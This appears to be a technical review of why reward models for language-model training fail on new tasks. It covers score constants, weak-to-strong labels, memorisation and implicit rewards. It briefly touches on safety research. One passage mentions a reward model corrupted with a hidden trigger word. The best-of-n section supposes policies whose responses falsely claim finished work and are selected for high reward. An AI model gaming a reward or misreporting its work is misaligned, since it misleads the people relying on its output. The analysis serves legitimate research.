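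$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For any two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The loss therefore stays the same, and so do pairwise accuracy, best-of-several accuracy and the order of responses within a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

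Suppose a reward model scores a good summary 2 and a bad one 0, and a good program 7 and a bad one 5. A second model gives the summaries the same scores but scores the good program −3 and the bad one −5. Both models have the same pairwise loss because each scores the good output 2 points above the bad one. With a threshold of 4, the first model accepts the bad program and the second rejects the good one.

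Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a collection of responses rated for helpfulness. For five of the six, a score threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26–35% on the other half, but 46–60% on a related collection, HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may be justified, since the responses in the two collections come from different sources, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

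Average rewards have the same weakness. If a policy earns a mean reward of 3.1 on seen tasks and 1.4 on unseen ones, the difference doesn't show that it does worse on the unseen tasks, because a different choice of constants could reverse it. A generalisation gap therefore has to be measured with an independent score. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is safer, because each constant affects both policies equally. Policy training can also tolerate the constants, since each one shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt by the same amount.

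The constants that a trained model produces carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated them from the average score of other responses to the same prompt, subtracted them, and used the corrected scores to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, whereas it should have risen if the constants were pure noise. These falls are substantial, because the original scores had beaten random selection by only about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The largest was in a model trained purely on comparisons. Such models evidently learn something about which prompts get good responses, but nothing in the training loss guarantees that this knowledge will hold on a new task.

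Developers can determine the constants by changing how they train the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to match each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between responses. The responses it selected were rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by an otherwise identical model trained only on the differences, though its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Developers can also compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out is compatible with the theory. The constants then no longer cancel, so the labels constrain them.

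### Averaging over tasks

Even with a measure that avoids the constants, a result on several tasks depends on how developers combine them. Suppose one held-out task has 900 pairs, of which the reward model ranks 90% correctly. Four others have 25 pairs each, and it ranks 60% of those correctly. Pooling all 1,000 pairs gives

$$\frac{900 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.60}{1000} = 87\%$$

while averaging the five tasks gives

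$$\frac{90 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 60}{5} = 66\%$$

The pooled figure estimates accuracy on a new pair drawn from the same mixture, nine-tenths of which belongs to one task. The average by task weights each task equally, so it is the natural summary for a claim about unseen tasks, but it is noisier. A measured accuracy of 60% on 25 pairs has a standard error of about 10 points. The standard error is about 4 points for the average of the five tasks and 1 point for the pooled figure. Neither of these errors includes the uncertainty from the choice of these five tasks. Developers can publish both averages, along with the accuracy and number of pairs for each task, to show readers where the 21-point difference comes from.

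### Chance and human agreement

An accuracy of 66% is hard to interpret without a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is chance, although a simple rule based on response length can do better. According to Le and colleagues, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. Always choosing the longer response would therefore score 59% on Anthropic Helpful, and always choosing the shorter one would score up to 66% on RAIL.

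Agreement between annotators is the upper reference point, since no model can consistently match labels on which people themselves differ, but a model can score somewhat above it. In Stiennon and colleagues' test on news summaries, labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. If each labeller independently gives the majority answer with probability $p$ on every pair, two labellers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 66.9% when $p$ is about 79%. A reward model that always gave the majority answer would then match a single labeller about 79% of the time.

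The same rate of agreement between labellers can come from different patterns of disagreement. If people are unanimous on about a third of pairs and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect model would match a single labeller only 66.9% of the time, so the reward model's 66.5% on that test would be almost perfect. If disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs, the same score would be more than 12 points short of perfect. Developers need several labels for each pair to tell these cases apart.

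### Weak labels and a change of dataset

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising systems whose work they cannot fully check.

The experiment used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, the researchers trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels for half of the training data. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, and the researchers trained a larger reward model, the student, on those labels. They tested each student on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. They did this for two model families, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher for Llama,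 a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher for Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter student for both. This gave 12 tests on datasets the students had trained on and 24 on new ones.

Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the teacher's accuracy on collection $E$ after training on collection $S$, and $A_m(S,E)$ the student's. For a new collection $T$, the three transfer measures are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Raw gain} &= A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)\\
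\text{Out-of-distribution gain} &= A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)\\
\text{Net transfer} &= \text{Out-of-distribution gain} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The last formula subtracts any loss on the training collection. For example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with the SEAM labelling method beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72.

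Le and colleagues also report an older measure. It compares the teacher with a large model trained on original labels, and is the share of the gap between their scores that the student closes. This ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the large model 88.05%, so a student that scored 0.82 points above the teacher closed about 1,000% of the gap.

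The main remedy tested was anchoring. During training, a frozen copy of the original large model processes the same responses, and the student pays a penalty for moving its hidden representations away from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The second term is the mean squared distance between the two models' final-layer representations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The aim is to preserve general knowledge from pre-training that the student might lose while fitting one collection. The results for reward models trained on HelpSteer3 show one case in which this worked well and one in which it didn't:

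| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama student, weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama student, weak labels and anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large Llama model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen teacher | 75.7% | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen student, weak labels | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
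| Qwen student, weak labels and anchoring | 76.1% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Large Qwen model, original labels | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |

On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring made the Llama student as accurate as the model trained on original labels. With Qwen, it lowered the student's accuracy to 2.6 points below the teacher's, and changing the anchor's strength or layer didn't fix this. Better labels didn't either, since the large Qwen model trained on original labels also did worse than the small teacher.

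Students trained on weak labels without anchoring outscored their teachers on new collections in 22 of the 24 tests, tied in one and fell 0.04 points behind in the other. The title *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* suggests a larger reversal than these results show. But a student can outscore its teacher and still be a poor reward model. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 1.5 points over its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but reached only 54.4%, while choosing the longer response would have scored 59%.

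An unseen collection can also be easier than the one a model was trained on, as two harmlessness collections show. A large Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless with the original labels ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly on its own test set and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. Subtracting the first model's unseen score from its seen score gives a gap of about −20 points, which mainly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

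Comparing each student with a large model trained on the target collection's original labels removes much of this effect. Le and colleagues split the remaining deficit in two:

$$\underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{orig}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{orig}},T)}_{\text{change of collection}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{orig}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{weak}},T)}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

Here $m_T^{\text{orig}}$ and $m_S^{\text{orig}}$ are large models trained on the original labels of the target and source collections, and $m_S^{\text{weak}}$ is the student. Averaged over the 24 tests, training on the source collection instead of the target reduced performance by 5.22 points. Weak labels reduced it by another 1.15 points without anchoring and 0.23 points with it. Anchoring therefore removed four-fifths of the loss from weak labels, but only about a seventh of the total loss.

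In five of the 24 tests, anchored students gained less over their teachers than students without anchoring. In the Llama experiment with HelpSteer3, a related method that penalises changes to the model's weights did better than anchoring on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful. In a first test beyond pairs of responses, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses on 48.9% of UltraFeedback prompts with anchoring, compared with 45.2% without it. Le and colleagues leave training policies against these reward models to later work.

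### New preferences on familiar topics

Le and colleagues' experiment changed the rules behind the labels along with the prompts. RMGAP, Zhou and Li's benchmark, keeps the topic fixed and changes what the user wants. It has 1,097 instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, language models wrote four responses to one prompt. The responses differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different response the right one. In an instance about the meaning of "armed robbery", the terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the ranking changes with the wording.

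In this pairing, each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model can't do well by always preferring one style. If it always put the same response first, it would score 25% on best-of-four accuracy. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, and the best, Qwen3-235B, reached 49.27%. Qwen3-235B is a large general-purpose language model that they prompted to rank all four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained to produce scores, reached 49.16%.

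The two models had similar accuracy but differed far more in consistency, the share of cases in which all three wordings of a request produced the same complete ranking. The small model was consistent in 57.95% of cases and the large one in 16.34%. A policy trained with the large model's rankings could therefore receive different rewards for the same behaviour after a harmless change of wording.

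The small model scored lowest on reasoning, at 42.0%, compared with 56.1% on chat. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the responses differed only in style, and solutions to a mathematics problem leave less room for stylistic differences. The low score therefore isn't evidence that the model fails to recognise correct reasoning. It is also unclear how close to 100% a person would get. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, with a manual check of 20% of instances, and the main results don't compare the reward models with human readers.

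### Test cases on which reward models disagree

On most easy pairs, good reward models agree, so labelling those pairs does little to separate them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, spend the labelling effort where two models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool built by rewriting questions from six public benchmarks, and collected five responses to each. Ten reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models $A$ and $B$, they looked for the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt with the largest value of

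$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

Disagreement between two models is largest when one strongly prefers $y_1$ and the other strongly prefers $y_2$. The researchers used ten cases for each of the 45 pairings of models, or 450 in total, whereas labelling every pair of responses would have meant 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged which response was better, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins and losses into a ranking. On 200 cases, three language-model judges agreed with the majority vote of three researchers between 92.5% and 94.5% of the time, so the choice of judge probably matters little.

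The top-ranked reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases, and the bottom-ranked model in 24.9%. These figures cover only cases where two models disagreed. One of the two must be right and the other wrong, so the average should be about 50%, and it is 49.9%. A model at 25% is usually wrong when it disagrees with one of the other nine, but it may still rank most ordinary pairs correctly.

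Luo and colleagues found that their ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2. It also conflicts with RMGAP's ranking of the four models that appear under the same names in both studies. From highest to lowest pairwise accuracy on RMGAP, these are Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. In the disagreement test, the last two rank above the first two. Two of the six pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so Kendall's tau is −0.33. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer choosing among them would choose differently depending on which test of generalisation they used.

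Part of the conflict may come from the rescaling, which uses each model's lowest and highest scores across all prompts. These scores depend on the prompt constants that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. If one model's constants vary widely, rescaling shrinks the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. The formula then selects cases in which the other model is most confident and therefore more likely to be right. A model could therefore lose many disputes without being worse at ranking responses. Rescaling the differences within each prompt would be a simple way to check this.

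### When a new dataset or preference is a new task

None of these studies isolates the effect of a new task. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the datasets also differ in length and labelling. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens respectively. Anthropic's labels are human choices between two responses, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. A new dataset counts as a new task only if its prompts ask for something that was absent from training. Otherwise, it tests a new source of prompts, responses and labels.

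A new preference is a harder case because it changes what counts as success. In RMGAP, the prompt states the preference, so a reward model has the information it needs and a wrong ranking is a real error. But two datasets can follow different preferences that their prompts don't state. If annotators for one dataset reward thorough answers and those for another reward short ones, the same two responses to the same prompt may have opposite labels. A reward model trained on the first dataset cannot infer the second preference, so its lower accuracy on the second dataset reflects conflicting labels, which better generalisation would not resolve.

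Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on paraphrased or translated responses and on pairs of responses from mathematics and programming. They compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response using the probabilities a language model assigns to it. The ordinary models usually did better on the reworded responses but had no consistent advantage in the new domains. A test on paraphrases therefore cannot replace a test on new tasks, even for choosing between two types of reward model.

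Developers can measure the effect of new tasks alone by holding out whole task families from one collection and using the same annotators, labelling rules and response-writing models for the training and held-out families. They can also train a second reward model on the held-out families to check whether those tasks are simply harder.

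## Why reward models fail on new tasks

A reward model can rank every training pair correctly and still have learned the wrong rule, because many rules give the same ranking on those pairs. Some of these rules differ only by a constant added to every reward for a given prompt, which never changes the ranking of responses to that prompt. Others differ in how they rank pairs unlike those in training, so a test on familiar tasks doesn't reveal which rule the model learned.

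### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

Suppose that every training task asks for an explanation, and that the better explanation is always the longer one. The new task asks for brief factual answers, and the better answer is always the shorter one. Let the reward be a weighted sum of a response's quality $q$ and its length $l$:

$$r = a\,q + b\,l$$

In every training pair, the preferred response is 1 unit better and 2 units longer, so it leads by $a + 2b$ points. On the new task, it is 1 unit better and 2 units shorter, so it leads by $a - 2b$. Three different rewards give the same lead in training:

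| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | Lead in training | Lead on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Length only | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | −5 |
| Mixture | 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

All three have the same training loss and rank every new pair from the training tasks correctly. On the new task, the first ranks every pair correctly, while the other two rank every pair wrongly and with high confidence. The mixture, for example, gives the better answer only a 5% chance of being preferred.

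Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, finds the mixture. Every pair increases $b$ twice as much as $a$, so if both weights start at zero, $b$ stays twice as large as $a$. Length gets the larger weight only because it varies more between responses. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change the ratio.

Pairs in which the better response is shorter would help, since neither the mixture nor the length-only reward fits them. Failed attempts can help in the same way when training a robot's reward model. But a real reward model has billions of weights instead of two, so it can memorise a few exceptions and keep the length rule.

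### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having trained on it. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares the average probability that the model gives to the human's choice in two conditions:

$$\text{Memorisation} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big]}_{\text{seen}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{unseen}}$$

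If the probability is 95% with the pair in training and 30% without it, the pair scores 0.65. A pair at 95% in both conditions scores zero, because the model would have ranked it correctly without training on it. To estimate the two average probabilities, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, with each pair included for 20 models and left out for five. Each split kept all of a user's conversations together, so that a model couldn't learn a user's tastes from a training conversation and apply them to a held-out one.

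The researchers used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,396 users in 38 countries, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States, with responses from a single model. The researchers trained reward models with 1 billion parameters for three passes through the data, partly to bring out memorisation. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass, and the longer training reduced it from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

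To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as the difference in length, the strength of the user's preference and the models that wrote the responses. They trained a small network to predict the seen score, the unseen score and memorisation from these features, then split each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. The contributions below have no natural unit and can only be compared with one another.

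The strength of the user's preference mattered much more for seen pairs than for unseen ones (0.35 against 0.11 on PRISM, and 0.83 against 0.38 on Community Alignment). This suggests that the models did not simply learn general rules for clear cases and memorise the difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the result to the Bradley–Terry loss, which a model can keep reducing by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. The PRISM result is partly a product of the training loss, which used the strength of each preference. The loss for Community Alignment didn't, so the similar pattern there is better evidence.

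Second, reward models memorise features of how people built the dataset. On PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each response contributed most to memorisation (0.45, compared with 0.25 for strength of preference). The reward models had learned to recognise the 21 models by their styles and ranked these models much as users did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85. This helps on PRISM but not on a task where one model writes every response.

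On Community Alignment, the corresponding feature was that the user had at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from these users, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the recruitment wave as the likely cause, because they found no difference in English proficiency or topics. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't rule out that these users simply wanted different answers.

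Third, as in the worked example, length and complexity contributed at least twice as much to the reward models' predictions for unseen pairs as for seen ones (0.36 against 0.15 on PRISM, and 0.20 against 0.10 on Community Alignment). By default, the models gave higher scores to longer responses and to those that complied with the request, so they had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred response was a single word.

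A reward model has no memorised exceptions for a new task, so it can only apply its default rule. This claim about new tasks is an inference, because the study held out users rather than tasks. The study's results are also associations between features and scores, and each average on held-out data comes from only five models.

### An early test across 69 shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did change the task in an older study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training a reward model and another for testing it. Some shifts were simply extreme, such as training on Python programming and testing on American history. Others each tested for one suspected failure. One of these reverses the worked example, with preferred responses that are always shorter in training and longer in the test. It is among the 15 shifts that the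 researchers kept as a harder benchmark because ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly across them.

To separate poor transfer from lack of ability, the researchers divided a reward model's accuracy on the new dataset by the accuracy it could reach after training on that dataset. After training on Python, LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, ranked 84% of the history pairs correctly, which was 87% of the accuracy it could reach by training on history. Results like this suggested that the model had learned a general idea of following instructions.

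The probing shifts contradicted that conclusion. In one, the prompt gave an instruction and mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, and the reward model often ranked the disobedient response higher. Larger models did better across the extreme shifts but, on average, no better across the probing ones.

Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more likely under the original language model (the one with lower perplexity). Across the shifts, the accuracies of the reward model and the rule had a correlation of 0.7, so the reward model tended to do worse where the rule did worse. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of test pairs, but it picked the response that followed the instruction on only 66%.

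Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour likely responses because fine-tuning picks up features that were common in pre-training, such as an agreeable persona, which likely text also tends to have. They describe their evidence for this as weak. A more obvious explanation is that the reward model could have learned to favour likely responses as a shortcut, since these were usually the better ones in training. If so, the reward model should make the same mistakes as a ranking by likelihood most often where the shortcut had worked best in training, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2).

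Verhoeven and colleagues' results on human preferences confirm part of this account, since their reward models also favoured compliant responses on unseen pairs. The results give less support to the idea of an agreeable persona. Sycophancy contributed little to the predictions, and the models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question. A general preference for flattery would have made those pairs easier. The researchers didn't measure the probability the base model assigned to each response, so their results don't settle whether the original explanation is correct.

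### Rewards implied by a policy

The form of a reward model also affects what it learns from the same pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting policy still implies a reward for each response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by the log ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely. The KL penalty uses the same log ratio, but here it is the reward itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports early signs that policies trained with its method generalise about as well as those trained with an explicit reward, and leaves a fuller comparison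 to later work.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately explicit and implicit reward models rank pairs of responses. Both could fit the training data, but the implicit model generalised less well. Across five settings that differed from training, its accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This undermines one suggested reason for its failures, that it has a harder task than an explicit model because it must learn to do both. Its reward measures how much more likely a response has become relative to the starting model, so a correct response can score highly even if it remains very unlikely. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that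 visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but produced no correct routes.

The explanation they support concerns words. Consider one training step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$, and suppose that only the final layer changes. For an explicit model, the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ changes in proportion to

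$$\big\langle h(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-) \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score rises if the response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one. Since hidden representations reflect meaning, the two responses needn't share any words.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact tokens. If training favours "Yes" over "No", the reward for "Sure" can fall even though it means the same as "Yes". This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability away from the alternatives. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training.

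The effect was most extreme in a small experiment. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, then reworded the phrases. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, preferring disagreement in nearly every pair.

On ordinary preference data, explicit models kept their advantage on reworded responses but not in new domains. Averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters show the size of the differences, both after training on UltraFeedback and after training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems:

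| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

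After training on UltraFeedback, implicit reward models did about 6 points worse than explicit ones on reworded responses but about 10 points better on mathematics and code. The theory predicts that explicit models have no particular advantage in a new domain, but it doesn't explain why they did so much worse. Lin and colleagues report an average over several kinds of shift, which can hide such a reversal.

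The reward models in the last row were almost perfectly accurate on mathematics but did no better than guessing on chat and code. In GENIES, by contrast, LLaMA-30B trained on Python reached 84% accuracy on history, which is also an extreme shift. The GENIES model was larger, and its test pairs matched clearly good responses with clearly bad ones. Either difference could explain the gap. The GENIES result is therefore weak evidence that reward models transfer well when the better response is harder to identify.

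### Remedies and how far researchers tested them

Clymer and colleagues also tested ways of adapting a language model on new tasks. The best method, mass mean shift, finds a direction in the hidden representation that separates good responses from bad. On their 15 hardest shifts from training to test data, it scored 12 for improvement and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4, on a scale where picking the likelier response scores 0 and training on the target data would score about 48. Mass mean shift was still close to chance or below it on six of those shifts. When training and test data came from the same dataset, fine-tuning did better, with 94% accuracy compared with 86% for mass mean shift.

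**Regularising hidden states.** The linear layer of a reward model starts with random weights, and training it can distort the hidden representations learned in pre-training. To limit this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the part of the language model that predicts text and trained it alongside the reward:

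$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for being able to write the preferred response. Representation anchoring has the same aim.

With 40,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of preference data, the method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on new pairs from that mixture. Accuracy rose more on two other datasets, from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 73.0% on MT-Bench. Freezing the representations, which preserves them completely, gave worse results than ordinary training on all three datasets.

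Yang and colleagues tested on new datasets but did not hold out any tasks. Their method's effect was uneven even within one kind of task, the reasoning part of RewardBench. With the same 40,000 pairs, the best version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.9% to 82.5%, but just discouraging overconfident predictions raised it to 79.7%. For a 2-billion-parameter model, one version raised accuracy from 64.8% to 77.0% and another lowered it to 61.5%.

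**Reducing the influence of shortcut-prone pairs.** Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual responses, which are edited versions of the preferred response with the same content but a different surface. Simple rules shorten it, remove its formatting or make its tone more neutral. If the preferred response's lead changes a lot after such an edit, the model is probably relying on the surface. During training, the method computes a sensitivity $s$ for each pair from the average change in the lead, plus a penalty whenever the ranking flips. It then gives the pair the weight

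$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

If an edit reduces the lead from 1.2 to 0.8 points, the sensitivity is 0.4, so the pair counts 60% as much as usual. The method doesn't train on the edited responses. When the researchers added them as extra preference pairs, accuracy fell slightly.

After training on HelpSteer3, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 69.0% to 73.1% on the benchmark RM-Bench. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide, it rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model went from being misled by surface features to doing no better than chance. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.8% to 54.4% on the same part. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1. As in the previous study, the benchmarks are new datasets, but no task family was held out of training.

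Reweighting wouldn't help in the worked example, because every training pair depends on length to the same extent and would get the same lower weight. The ratio between $a$ and $b$ wouldn't change, and the reward model would still fail on the new task. Liu and colleagues' method needs some training pairs in which the shortcut doesn't favour the better response. It also covers only the shortcuts for which someone has written an editing rule, and a rule for length or formatting may miss a preference for one model's style.

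**Finding unstable features.** *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches reward models' hidden representations for signs that a harmless change to a response has reversed the models' ranking. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a hidden representation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one response. The researchers created reversals by changing the words that the score was most sensitive to, or by adding phrases such as a claim that the response was safe. In a deliberately corrupted model, they also used a hidden trigger word.

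The researchers then used a small classifier to distinguish altered pairs from unaltered ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and reworded pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 50.9% using the original representation. They also trained a correction to the score. On the same data and model, it restored the right ranking for 81.3% of pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of reworded ones, so reworded pairs were much easier to detect than to correct.

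The experiments in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* do not test new tasks. The main experiments trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset with the same type of alteration, although the paper also reports good detection on new variants of the alterations. It used RewardBench 2 to check whether the repairs damaged general accuracy. The learned correction left the Llama model's score almost unchanged, but a cruder repair that suppressed suspicious features lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 83.0% to below 60%.

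A detector of this kind flags rankings that change when they shouldn't, so it can miss a reward model that is consistently wrong on a new task. In the worked example, the mixture would give the same wrong ranking after any rewording that kept the lengths and quality the same.

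## Training a policy against a reward model on a new task

A policy trained against a reward model can turn out badly even if the reward model ranks held-out pairs well. Held-out pairs contain responses collected beforehand, whereas a policy in training generates its own and learns to repeat the ones that score highest. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, its accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changes, but the policy can learn to produce that kind of response most of the time. In case 3, the policy is trained on a task that is new to the reward model, so no comparisons from that task have corrected such errors.

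### How selection finds the errors

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and developers keep the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, so the effect of a flaw in the reward model is easy to calculate.

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses are worthless but outscore all the others, perhaps because they claim to have finished work that they never started. The reward model ranks the other 99% correctly. It then makes a mistake only when a pair contains one worthless response and one ordinary one, so its accuracy on random pairs is

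$$1 - 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 98\%$$

The best of 16 responses is worthless whenever at least one of the 16 is, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

If a new task raises the share of worthless responses to 5%, the reward model's accuracy falls only to about 90%, but the response it scores highest out of 16 is worthless 56% of the time.

A little more detail shows when selection stops helping. Let the quality of ordinary responses be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let worthless ones have a quality of 0. The best of $n$ ordinary responses has an average quality of $100n/(n+1)$. With a share $b$ of worthless responses, the selected response therefore has an average quality of

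$$100\,(1-b)^n\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Responses sampled | Worthless pick, familiar task (1%) | Average quality | Worthless pick, new task (5%) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 5% | 48 |
| 4 | 4% | 77 | 19% | 65 |
| 16 | 15% | 80 | 56% | 41 |
| 64 | 47% | 52 | 96% | 4 |

Quality peaks at nine or ten samples on the familiar task and at four on the new one. Developers who chose 16 samples because that number worked well on the familiar task would get worse results on the new task than if they had kept the first response.

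Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the policy instead of choosing among its responses. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

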